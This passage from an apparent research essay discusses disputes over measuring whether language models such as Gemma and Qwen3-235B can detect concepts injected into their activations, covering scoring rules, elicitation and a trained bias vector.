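Several of these disputes are about how large an ability is. The bias towards "yes", preferences for certain digits, the choice of injection layer and Ferrara's nearly constant answers all affect how much of a score reflects the ability, or how much of the ability the score misses. These disputes fit the ordinary idea of underelicitation, and researchers can settle them by measuring margins on control questions with the same baseline, correcting thresholds, and asking about the same injection in several ways.

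Singh and colleagues' objections concern what the ability is, which better elicitation can't settle. Even if a prompt raised Gemma's detection rate from 38% to 100% with no false alarms, Gemma might still be detecting anything unusual, and its reports might still come from a direct causal route with no self-monitoring. Deciding between these accounts takes experiments in which they predict different results, such as the trials with unusual prompts.

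The argument over content matters to both groups because it determines which score to use. With injections at layer 30, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9% at any layer. Lindsey's strict scoring, which also requires the right name, would miss most of an ability to notice a disturbance, while the detection rate would greatly overstate an ability to know what one has been made to think about.

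The bias vector that Macar, Yang and colleagues trained for Gemma3-27B raised the model's detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tried the vector on the unusual prompts, which could connect the two kinds of dispute. If the altered model reported those prompts as injections too, the vector would have brought out a general sensitivity to anything odd. If it reported only real injections, the case that the hidden ability concerns the model's own activations would be much stronger.
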